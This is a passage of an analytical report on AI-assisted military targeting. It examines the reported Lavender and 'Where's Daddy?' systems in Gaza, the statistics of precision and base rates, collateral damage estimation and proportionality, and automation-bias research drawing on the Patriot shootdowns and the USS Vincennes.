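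*From Democracies to Autocracies (2026)* lists three factors through which Lavender expands Israel's coercive power: loose definitions of a military target, a 10% margin of error, and integration with other military systems. The definition may matter more than the margin of error, because staff can only count errors by comparing the results with some definition of membership in an armed group.

### What "accurate" hides

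In an invented example, a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters and 970,000 are civilians. An army scores all of them and considers two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of fighters marked) | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate (share of civilians marked) | 5% | 0.5% |
| Fighters marked | 27,000 | 18,000 |
| Civilians marked | 48,500 | 4,850 |
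| Total marked | 75,500 | 22,850 |
| Precision (share of those marked who are fighters) | 36% | 79% |
| Share of all adults classified correctly | 95% | 98% |

With the lower threshold, the developer could truthfully call the system 95% accurate, even though almost two-thirds of the people on the list are civilians. Civilians outnumber fighters by about 32 to 1, so the 5% of civilians the system marks are a larger group than the 90% of fighters it marks. A program that marked nobody would be more accurate, because it would be right about 97% of adults.

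The higher threshold gives a much more accurate list, but it misses 12,000 fighters. A commander who moves to the lower threshold to find more of them adds 9,000 fighters and 43,650 civilians to the list, or nearly five civilians for every additional fighter. Only 17% of the added people are fighters, a far lower share than in the list as a whole. Missed fighters may also go on to kill people, so lives are at stake with either threshold. Whoever sets the threshold, even if it is labeled a technical setting, decides how many civilians the army may put at risk to find one more fighter.

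A loose definition of "member" can make the same list look more accurate. Suppose that 2,000 of the 4,850 civilians whom the system marks at the higher threshold are police officers or civil defence workers. If reviewers count them as members, the list's precision rises from 79% to 88%, although the same 22,850 people are on it.

### The allegations about Lavender

Abraham's investigation for *+972* and its Hebrew partner Local Call draws on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. In earlier wars, the officers said, only senior commanders counted as "human targets" whom the army could bomb at home, and staff compiled evidence on each one individually. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as such a target. It did not know who most of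 the junior members were, so it used Lavender to supply names. Four of the officers said the system marked about 37,000 people as suspected fighters at its peak.

About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and found that it had classified 90% of them correctly. According to the sources, the army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name to confirm that the target was a man, for example by listening to the target's voice.

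The 90% is a precision figure, because everyone in the sample was already on the list, so it does not show how many fighters Lavender missed. If it held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were wrongly on the list. A spokesman could have described the same result as an error rate well under 1% by dividing by Gaza's 2.3 million residents instead.

With a sample of 300 names, the true figure would very probably lie between 87% and 93%. The definition is a bigger concern than this margin of error, because the staff reportedly checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its military wing. The result also applied only to the threshold in use at the time. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that broader definitions brought in police officers and civil defence workers. As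 in the invented example, lowering the threshold is likely to add a group with a much larger share of civilians than the existing list.

B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Checking that the target was male would catch the mistake if the phone had gone to his wife, but not if it had gone to another man. Other sources said Lavender also wrongly flagged relatives of militants and people who had the same name and nickname as a militant.

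Some of the officers defended the system. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument is reasonable, since grief and anger affect judgement and there is no public error rate for human analysts doing the same work. But a system with a lower error rate can still make many more errors if it names far more people. If analysts working by hand named 50 people and were wrong about 20% of them, they would wrongly list 10 people, compared with Lavender's 3,700. Ben Daniel (2026) makes this point more broadly in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, writing that accuracy is not the same as restraint.

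The 37,000 figure is the number of people whom the software marked, not the number whom Israel attacked, and it changed whenever someone moved the threshold. The testimony also conflicts on timing. One source said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two of the war, while others said that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks in. Different units may have worked differently, but it is unclear how much the two periods overlapped.

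### The tool that signalled when a man was home

Lavender produced names, but the air force also needed locations to bomb. According to Abraham's sources, officers copied names from the lists into tracking programs, including one they called "Where's Daddy?". These programs followed thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family's house, which the officer could then mark for bombing. Fairly junior officers could decide whom to track. One said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

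Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm any other technical details. It argues that a phone's location is not accurate enough for a strike on a particular person. Estimates from phone masts are imprecise, and damage to Gaza's network and the lack of electricity for charging phones made them worse. Even an accurate location would not show whether the person was with the phone.

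These errors can combine with errors in the score. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of the people on a list are fighters and that 80% of the phones are with their listed owners. If the two are independent, an alert leads to a fighter 72% of the time. Often they are not independent. When a fighter gives his phone to his brother, the software may give the brother the fighter's high score and track him, so the alert will seem to confirm that the right man has come home. Abraham also reports strikes that hit a house when the target was not there, because officers had not verified his location in real time.

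### The Israeli reply and later reporting

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects most of this. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. It says a person's inclusion in the database cannot be the sole basis for identifying him as a target. Under IDF procedures, a trained analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. The IDF does not mention "Where's Daddy?" in either statement, although it told the Guardian that it rejects the claim of a policy to kill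 tens of thousands of people in their homes.

This dispute may be partly about words, since a database can contain a score for each person. But the IDF's denial that it uses software to predict who is a fighter is harder to reconcile with the 2023 lecture. Abraham reports that the Unit 8200 officer said there, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". Perhaps he was describing a different tool, or perhaps the IDF regards a ranking as a research aid and not as an identification. The dispute is also about practice, because the officers allege that nobody required them to follow the IDF's procedures during the first weeks of the war, and the IDF does not answer that allegation by quoting the procedures.

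The Jerusalem Post reports that the IDF also told the Washington Post its tools had, if anything, "minimized collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate. This could be true when an analyst uses the database to find evidence she would otherwise have missed. Outsiders would need error rates from before and after the IDF adopted the tools to test the claim.

In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary with 24 unnamed Israeli insiders. Some describe AI systems that identified large numbers of suspected low-ranking Hamas members, according to Anews' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026). The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film contains no independent verification, that its makers did not ask the military to respond, and that the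 24 people do not all corroborate each other because they talk about different subjects. The Guardian, which produced the film, replies in Arab News' *‘NAZA’ team spoke to more than 100 sources for film* that the team interviewed over 100 sources and used leaked classified documents. It also says that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Associated Press have confirmed the use of AI-driven systems in Gaza.

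The film is weak as independent confirmation of the 2024 investigation, because Abraham is behind both. The other news organisations' work supports the general claim that Israel used such systems, but doesn't establish the figures of 37,000 or 90%. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* also criticises the film, saying that most of the witnesses were intelligence officers, who do not make the final decision to strike. The Guardian replies that the witnesses included people involved in final authorisation. The criticism matters for claims about what commanders considered before they approved an attack, but much less for claims about the scores, which intelligence officers were well placed to know about.

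No outsider can verify the central facts. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that the lack of independent access was a reason not to jump to conclusions. He added that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. His explanation fits errors caused by a loose label or a low threshold well, but it is less apt when a phone has changed hands without the army noticing.

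Fairly ordinary records could settle much of the dispute: the training labels, the threshold used each day, the results of the sample check and the definition the checkers used, and any evidence besides the score that an analyst consulted before each strike.

### Why a correct score does not settle the law

Even if a score correctly identifies a man as a member of Hamas, membership alone does not make him a lawful target. The IDF told the Guardian that the law permits attacks on members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and on people who directly participate in hostilities. A high score may not show that a man belongs to either category.

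Membership in an armed group is the harder category to define. The ICRC, in its 2009 guidance, counts people as members only if their continuous function is to fight. The United States uses a broader definition that can include people in supporting roles. Under the ICRC's definition, a cook or an accountant for the military wing remains a civilian unless he also fights. Working as a clerk in a Hamas-run ministry does not make someone a fighter under either definition. Police officers are also ordinarily civilians, unless they belong to the fighting forces or take part in the fighting.

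Descriptions of Lavender differ on what its score measures. Abraham describes it as the likelihood that a person is active in the military wing, while Wood and colleagues describe it as an inferred likelihood that the person poses a threat. The reported sample check tested for affiliation with Hamas. A clerk affiliated with Hamas could count as a correct result in that check and still be a civilian whom the army must not attack.

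A civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in hostilities. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito and Godsoe, 2026) discusses the ICRC's test for direct participation, which requires an act to meet all three of its criteria. The act must be likely to cause harm of a certain gravity, such as damage to military operations; it must cause that harm directly, which the ICRC takes to mean in one causal step; and its purpose must be to support one side against the other. Each criterion concerns a specific act. Months of phone records can show that a man's habits resemble those of fighters, but the resemblance does not identify an act or show that he is committing one now. If a shopkeeper carried ammunition to a firing position one night in March and has only run his shop since, soldiers may not attack him for it in May.

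Human Rights Watch argues that scoring reverses the presumption that people are civilians when their status is in doubt, because software marks people as military targets on the basis of behaviour that may be lawful. The argument is persuasive if an army attacks people because of their scores, but weaker if analysts use the scores only to decide whom to investigate and still presume that each person is a civilian until other evidence shows otherwise.

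The law does not express doubt as a percentage or demand certainty, which human analysts cannot offer either. But the presumption of civilian status protects each person separately, and a list's average precision does not show which people on it were wrongly identified. That remains true even if a list with 90% precision is as good as many identifications that armies have always acted on, as a defender of scoring could argue. One of Abraham's sources described the protocol in similar terms, saying that officers might not know whether the machine was right about a person but knew that "statistically it's fine". An analyst could often reduce the doubt about one man by finding out who has been using his phone this week. If that check is feasible, the duty to verify targets requires it, and an army that omits it cannot treat the absence of contrary evidence as proof that there was no doubt.

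## How expected civilian deaths are estimated and weighed

Even a strike on a genuine fighter or weapons store is lawful only if the expected civilian harm is not excessive, so staff forecast that harm before most planned strikes. The fullest public account of their method is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). American commands now use a later, classified version, 3160.01C, according to Defense Daily. In 2018 the Pentagon also dropped the method's numerical cut-off for civilian casualties from its doctrine. The 2015 text is still the best public guide to the arithmetic, but it may not show who has to approve a strike today.

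### From a target to a number

Suppose staff plan to bomb a weapons workshop next to a five-storey block of flats. They first need a positive identification of the workshop, and the analyst who makes the estimate relies mostly on other people for this. According to a footnote in the instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The estimate can't reveal such an error. If the workshop is actually a bakery, the estimate will leave out the people working there, because it counts people inside the target only when staff have classed the building as dual-use or suspect that human shields are there.

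Analysts then record what the surrounding buildings are used for. They look for ordinary homes and for sites on the off-limits lists, such as medical, religious and educational buildings.

The next step is to assess the weapon's effects. For each weapon, tables give a radius within which the danger to civilians is unacceptably high. In the early levels of the analysis, a person standing unprotected in the open outside that radius has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. The radius also allows for imprecision. If 90% of bombs land within 6 metres of the aiming point, and staff know the target's position to within 8 metres with 90% confidence, the combined error is √(6² + 8²) = 10 metres. The radius includes this error as well as the reach of the blast and fragments.

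If nothing civilian lies within the radius, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Here the flats are too close, so staff look for ways to reduce the harm. They can choose a smaller or more precise bomb, delay its fuse so it explodes underground or inside the workshop, or shift the aiming point. They can also recommend a direction of attack, since most fragments fly forward. Each restriction makes the mission harder and may put the aircrew in more danger.

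Staff usually count people only if these measures fail. The formula is:

casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

A regional table gives the number of people per 1,000 square feet for each type of building by day, by night and during special events. For people indoors, the casualty factor is 1.0 if any part of their building lies in the inner half of the radius and 0.25 if the building touches only the outer half.

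Suppose the block of flats has 10,000 square feet of floor space, half of it within the outer part of the radius. With an invented density of 4 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 8 by night, the estimate is 5 × 4 × 0.25 = 5 casualties by day and 10 by night. If one corner of the block fell in the inner half of the radius, the factor would rise to 1.0 and the estimates to at least 20 and 40. The method has only two factors, so the estimate can jump fourfold over a few metres even though the real danger does not. "Casualties" normally includes the injured, so the result is not strictly a forecast of deaths.

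Under the 2015 method, staff compared this estimate with the cut-off value in the rules of engagement. With a cut-off of 5, the day estimate would pass, and the paperwork would read "Day attack only". With a cut-off of 4, neither estimate would pass, and the decision would go to the Secretary of Defense or the president unless they had delegated it. The cut-off was a matter of policy, so officials could raise it without any change in the law on proportionality. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reported that in the war against the Islamic State, commanders considered a value for each target, and officials accepted more civilian casualties when they adopted a more aggressive strategy.

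The method doesn't account for weapons that malfunction, pedestrians and passing cars whose presence staff cannot predict, or secondary explosions. The last omission is serious when the target is a workshop full of explosives. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn analysts never to present the result as a precise "casualty count". When time is short, aircrew or forward controllers may make a spoken estimate instead, which the instruction calls a degraded mode with more risk.

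### How many people are still inside

Software has done parts of this work for years, such as measuring distances and drawing the radius on an image. The more important change is that it can now help estimate how many people are present. A table of normal densities is unreliable in a war, because one district may have emptied while a warehouse in the next is full of displaced families. The American instruction lets staff replace the table's figure with current intelligence on people's daily movements, provided they keep it up to date. Phone data can supply this intelligence for a whole city. If 2,000 phones were active in a district before an evacuation order and 500 are active now, software can infer that 75% of the residents have left.

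Suppose a building in the district normally houses 40 people, and the district average gives an estimate of 10 still inside. But everyone stayed, because an elderly resident could not travel and the other families, all relatives, would not leave without her. A strike that destroys the building may kill all 40. If officers may approve strikes with up to 20 expected deaths themselves, the error also means that no one more senior reviews the decision.

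These errors may not even out over many strikes. Suppose that 75 of 100 such buildings are empty and the other 25 still hold all 40 residents. The district total of 1,000 people and the average of 10 per building are both exactly right, but the estimate is wrong for every building. If the army picked buildings at random, its errors would cancel out overall. But an army that waits for a wanted man to come home to his family will mostly pick occupied buildings. In this extreme case, it would forecast 10 deaths for each strike and hit a building with 40 people in it every time. Real districts are less extreme, but the estimates will still be too low whenever the people who stay are concentrated in some buildings and the army strikes those.

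The phone count can be wrong too. A phone with a flat battery is counted as having left the district. If another 500 phones are still there but have no power, only half the residents have gone, and the estimate for the building should be 20. Small children have no phones, and a household that takes in relatives may hold more people than before the war.

An analyst could report the uncertainty rather than only an average. "Ten deaths" and "a one-in-four chance of forty deaths, otherwise none" have the same expected value, but a commander who hears the second estimate has an obvious reason to watch the building for an hour before she decides. If waiting is feasible, the duty to take precautions also favors doing so.

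Abraham's sources in the Lavender investigation described much the same calculation in Gaza. They said that software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of residents who had supposedly left the neighbourhood. In earlier operations the army had watched homes to see who was there, but these officers said it skipped this step to save time. One of them said that the model had no connection to reality. Human Rights Watch has also described an Israeli tool that uses phone data to monitor evacuation. The IDF told the Guardian that it uses a variety of methods and intelligence sources to make its assessments as accurate as possible. Both accounts could be true if the other methods were available but staff did not use them for low-ranking targets.

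### The limits reported in Gaza

According to Abraham's sources, the Israeli army decided early in the war that it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior fighter whom Lavender had marked. They said that on several occasions it approved killing more than 100 civilians for a battalion or brigade commander. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, by Patrick Kingsley and colleagues in the New York Times (2024), gives similar figures. An order on 7 October 2023 reportedly let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, even those on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had often needed to conclude that no civilians would be hurt, and the limit had rarely reached 10. The newspaper also reported strikes on a few senior leaders that endangered more than 100 people each. It said that from November 2023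 the army halved the limit for low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat.

The military acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said that its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. It told the Guardian that it assesses each strike individually, not by category, and that it does not attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive.

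The two investigations agree closely on the limit for junior fighters, and the military's acknowledgement makes it hard to dismiss them altogether. But the phrase "up to 20" can describe two different practices. The limit could have defined which strikes an officer had the authority to approve, with a separate judgement about each target, as the American cut-off was supposed to do. Or officers could have treated any strike with an estimate below 20 as acceptable. The IDF's reply describes the first practice, and Abraham's sources describe the second. Records of strikes that officers rejected even though the estimate was below the limit would help to show which practice they followed. If there were hardly any, the individual assessment probably had little effect on their decisions.

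Staff who apply a fixed limit to each target also assume that the target is genuine. If one person in ten on a list is not a fighter, as the reported check of Lavender found, then one strike in ten puts up to 20 civilians at risk for no military gain. The forecast of civilian deaths also omits the misidentified man, because staff counted him as the target.

### Whether proportionality can be computed

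An army can check a forecast of ten civilian deaths against the number of civilians who died. But that count cannot show whether the deaths were excessive, because that judgment requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and the two have no common unit.

A rule for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage might be "attack if the expected deaths are no more than *k* times the advantage". To use it, people would have to score the advantage and choose *k*. The advantage of destroying a bridge may be small on Monday and large on Tuesday, when an enemy brigade is due to cross it. A program might predict that destroying the bridge would delay the brigade by six hours, but the value of that delay depends on what the commander intends to do with the time, and only she can state that. Choosing *k* is harder still, because it means deciding how many civilians may die for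 a given gain. Software can then apply *k* consistently, but it is applying a judgement about proportionality that someone made earlier, without knowing the case. The rule also omits injuries and damage to civilian property, which the law counts.

Computation can still help. If two ways of attacking the workshop offer the same advantage and one is expected to kill three fewer people, a program can identify the better option without an exchange rate between lives and military advantage. It could also flag that a commander accepted 15 expected deaths for a junior fighter last week and refused 5 for a senior one today. She might have good reasons, but she should be able to explain them. Some cases are clear without a formula, such as killing 100 people to destroy one rifle. Software can't supply the answer in the many less clear cases, where reasonable officers would disagree.

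Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that decision-support tools push commanders towards relying on numbers. She grants that such tools can help to protect civilians, but worries that they may turn a legal and ethical judgement into a computation. She regards casualty cut-offs as an early example of a trend that AI is now speeding up. An officer who should ask whether killing a particular target justifies 15 expected civilian deaths may check only whether 15 is below a cut-off of 20. People also tend to keep their own judgements close to a number they have just seen, an effect that psychologists call anchoring.

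The American instruction contains a small piece of evidence for her view. Its overview of the estimation method lists five questions to answer before a strike, and the last asks both whether the harm would be excessive and whether the decision must go to a higher commander. The section on casualty estimates repeats that question but includes only the part about the higher commander. The same section restates the legal rule elsewhere, but an analyst who follows the worksheet ends with a number and the name of an approval level.

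One argument for explicit estimates is that they are easier to check than unrecorded intuitions. If a commander approved a strike on a forecast of 10 civilian deaths, investigators can ask where the 10 came from and how many people died, whereas they have little to examine if she simply felt the strike was acceptable. Sarah Holewinski, a former human rights adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended even the cut-off on similar grounds, telling Defense Daily that without such a value there is no "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about which casualties are acceptable.

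The reply is right in principle, but someone has to check the estimates. Military studies in 2010 and 2018 called for validating the American estimates against real-world data, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data*. The Pentagon has maintained that its process is rigorous, that it updates the method with analysis of strikes, and that it does not need statistics on how well the software tools perform. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the 2018 study, disagrees because he and others have seen differences between predicted and actual harm. Correcting these differences could help the military as well as civilians. If the estimates are systematically too high, commanders hold back from strikes they could lawfully carry out, and if they are too low, more civilians die than anyone approved.

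Checking a forecast also requires a reliable count after the strike. In its report on civilian casualties in 2025, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon is now called, counts casualties only where it concludes that they "more likely than not" occurred. Suppose ten strikes each had a 40% chance of killing one civilian. On average, they would kill four people, but the official count would be zero. A forecast of four would then look like an overestimate, and recalibrating it to match the official count would make it less accurate. There may also be fewer people to do this work. The Intercept (2025) reported that officials expected civilian-harm specialists to be moved to other jobs, although the command for the Middle East said its own team would continue.

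Dorsey's argument is therefore stronger against fixed limits than against forecasts. Without a forecast, commanders would still have to guess how many people are in the building, and nobody could learn from their mistakes. An army could keep the forecast but reduce its influence by having the commander write down, before she sees it, the military advantage she expects and the harm she would accept for it. She would then have to explain any change of mind, and an inquiry could read both entries.

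## What happens when a person reviews a machine's recommendation

Few reviewers write down their own view before they see what the software recommends. Most start from its answer, and they can then err by accepting bad advice or dismissing good advice.

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, an analyst nominates a milk tanker as a target because the software labelled it a missile launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. An analyst who expects the software to mark civilians may overlook a family in a courtyard because the software drew no box around them.

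Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake: rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgement. An officer who has seen a program fail twice might ignore its correct warning that a building is now a school. People can also anchor on a number, such as a confidence score or a casualty estimate, without trusting the machine that produced it. An officer may know that a confidence score of 0.9 means little and still feel surer of the target than she would have without it.

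When a system is more reliable, its rare errors can be harder to catch. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. One likely cause is habit, since a reviewer who has checked 500 recommendations without finding a mistake has little reason to expect one in the next.

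Even a perfectly alert reviewer can struggle to improve on an accurate model. Suppose a model can tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft 99% of the time, an analyst can do so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about roughly one aircraft in five, and the model will be right in 96% of those disagreements. If the analyst wants to be right as often as possible, she should always defer to the model, but then she will approve all its errors. If the model were right only 60% of the time, she would be right in 73% of the disagreements and should trust herself. Deferring to a good system is therefore not always a bias. To improve on it, she needs a way to identify the disagreements in which it is wrong, such as a second camera angle or the knowledge that the model does badly in snow.

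### Two experiments with aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to test how the public responds to a machine's advice. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

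Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI changed their answer in 20% of the rounds with AI advice, people with a moderate background in 25%, and those with the most in 16%. Their explanation is that complete beginners distrust AI, people who know something about it trust it too much, and people who know a lot are more measured. Participants also changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often when the picture was harder to read. Telling them that the AI had undergone "extensive testing and training" raised the rate by less than two points.

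The curve is fairly weak evidence of automation bias. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, and the switching rate counts bad changes together with sensible ones, such as correcting a wrong answer after good advice. Few respondents seem to have had a strong background in AI (only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI fully correctly), so the fall to 16% may depend on a small group.

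The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues separates right advice from wrong advice and includes future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same aircraft test. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to match each aircraft's wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape against a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten aircraft, with parts of the picture obscured. In eight of the nine conditions, they received advice that came from an AI or a human analyst, was labelled as extensively tested or still being tested, and was either right or wrong. In the ninth, they received no advice and could not revise their answer.

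The researchers measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer from the picture, and only when those rounds included AI advice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which people followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rounds in which people did not follow correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
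| Estimated chance of following wrong advice when it was given | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The table gives two rates for following wrong advice, 3.9% and 8.3% for the cadets and 9.0% and 18.2% for the civilians, because the two calculations use different sets of rounds. The 3.9% is apparently a share of all 516 cadet rounds, including those in which the advice was right. If the advice was wrong in about half of the 516 rounds, the cadets followed it in 20 of 258, or 7.8%. The same calculation for the civilians gives 143 of 796, or 18.0%. The study's statistical model, which uses only wrong-advice rounds and adjusts for differences between participants, gives similar rates of 8.3% and 18.2%. These rates are more useful for judging how often a reviewer lets bad advice through. The cadets did so about half as often as the civilians, although their rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.4% to 12.1%.

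The 45% figure for rejecting correct advice is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues classify it as algorithm aversion when someone receives correct advice and does not switch answers, but the number of rounds suggests that they also counted people whose first answer already agreed with the advice. If half of the cadets' rounds contained correct advice, they rejected it 89% of the time by this measure, which is hard to believe of people who had scored 77% on their own in practice. Most of them had probably got the answer right before seeing the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The near-identical rates therefore don't establish that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms.

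Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including teaching about AI, may explain why the cadets followed bad advice less often. But the cadets were also much better at the task. The task had only two possible answers, so the civilians' 52% accuracy in practice was barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. People's background in AI also did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets.

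The cadets were also almost twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was labelled as extensively tested, while the label made hardly any difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets responded to an assurance of testing, and a false assurance would have misled them more than it would have misled the civilians.

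Other limits make the results hard to apply to targeting. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. The cadets were volunteers earning a little course credit, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The researchers could not measure errors of omission, because participants had no chance to notice something the adviser had missed. The advice was also wrong about half the time, so participants could not develop the trust that builds over months with a reliable system. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, which probably reduced anchoring. For these last two reasons, an officer in a real headquarters might defer more than the cadets did, or she might defer less because she knows that a mistake could kill people.

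### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot is an autonomous weapon in automatic mode, so it is an imperfect comparison for decision support, but its crews, like reviewers, had to stop the software's mistakes before they killed someone.

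As the Tornado flew back towards its base in Kuwait, one battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's newly trained operators fired in what they believed was self-defence. FlightGlobal reports that vital parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, so the operators probably had little to check the software's classification against.

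The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms, and more than half of its missile alerts would have been wrong. The same problem arises when software scores a whole population to find the few who are fighters. The equipment meant to identify friendly aircraft also performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.

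After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put launchers on standby so they could take a second look before the system fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, studied the shootdowns at the request of the general in charge of air-defence training. Radar interference had created a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit the F-18.

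Only the Tornado case fits the usual account of automation bias, in which operators accept a machine's wrong classification. The officer in the F-18 case had not yet decided to attack. He either did not know or did not remember what the software would do with his order. A commander who can approve a target with one click could make the same kind of mistake if she thinks she is forwarding a file for further review but the next office treats her click as approval.

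### What Aegis showed on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian small boats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing about 290 people. Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

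The Navy inquiry in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) does not support that version. Aegis collected accurate data on the aircraft's position and height, but its designers never claimed it could identify an aircraft's type, so people had to decide that. The recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily within a commercial air corridor and transmitting the code the airport tower had assigned it. Its initial label on the ship was "unidentified assumed hostile".

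An operator's console then picked up a single military signal, of a kind the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. It may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airport that Flight 655 had just left. The operator had pointed the console's search range at the airport, and it did not follow the airliner automatically. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room disputed the identification.

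As the aircraft came closer, a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the read-out at his station would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser could have checked this on his own console but passed the report on. He later told investigators that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and not to the data. The large screens the captain relied on could not display altitude. About seven minutes passed between the first detection and the decision to fire.

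Medical experts who assisted the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced of a story misperceive whatever does not fit it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a different explanation. The captain asked about the aircraft by its old track number and was told it was descending, but the computer had already reassigned that number to an American jet, which was in fact descending. Both problems may have contributed, but if the track number was decisive, a better display might have done more than a calmer crew to prevent the disaster.

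Two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was flying straight at the ship and had not answered repeated warnings.

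Aegis made no recommendation about what the aircraft was, so nobody on the Vincennes rejected one. The case is better evidence that people can overlook correct data once they have made up their minds. It also includes an example of too much trust in a machine. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged from his own radar that the aircraft was an airliner, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. He did not say so because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture. The data on the Vincennes was good, but he could not see that its crew had misread it.

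Telling crews to be more sceptical of their equipment might have saved the Tornado, but it would have encouraged people on the Vincennes to keep ignoring accurate read-outs.

### What a reviewer needs in order to judge

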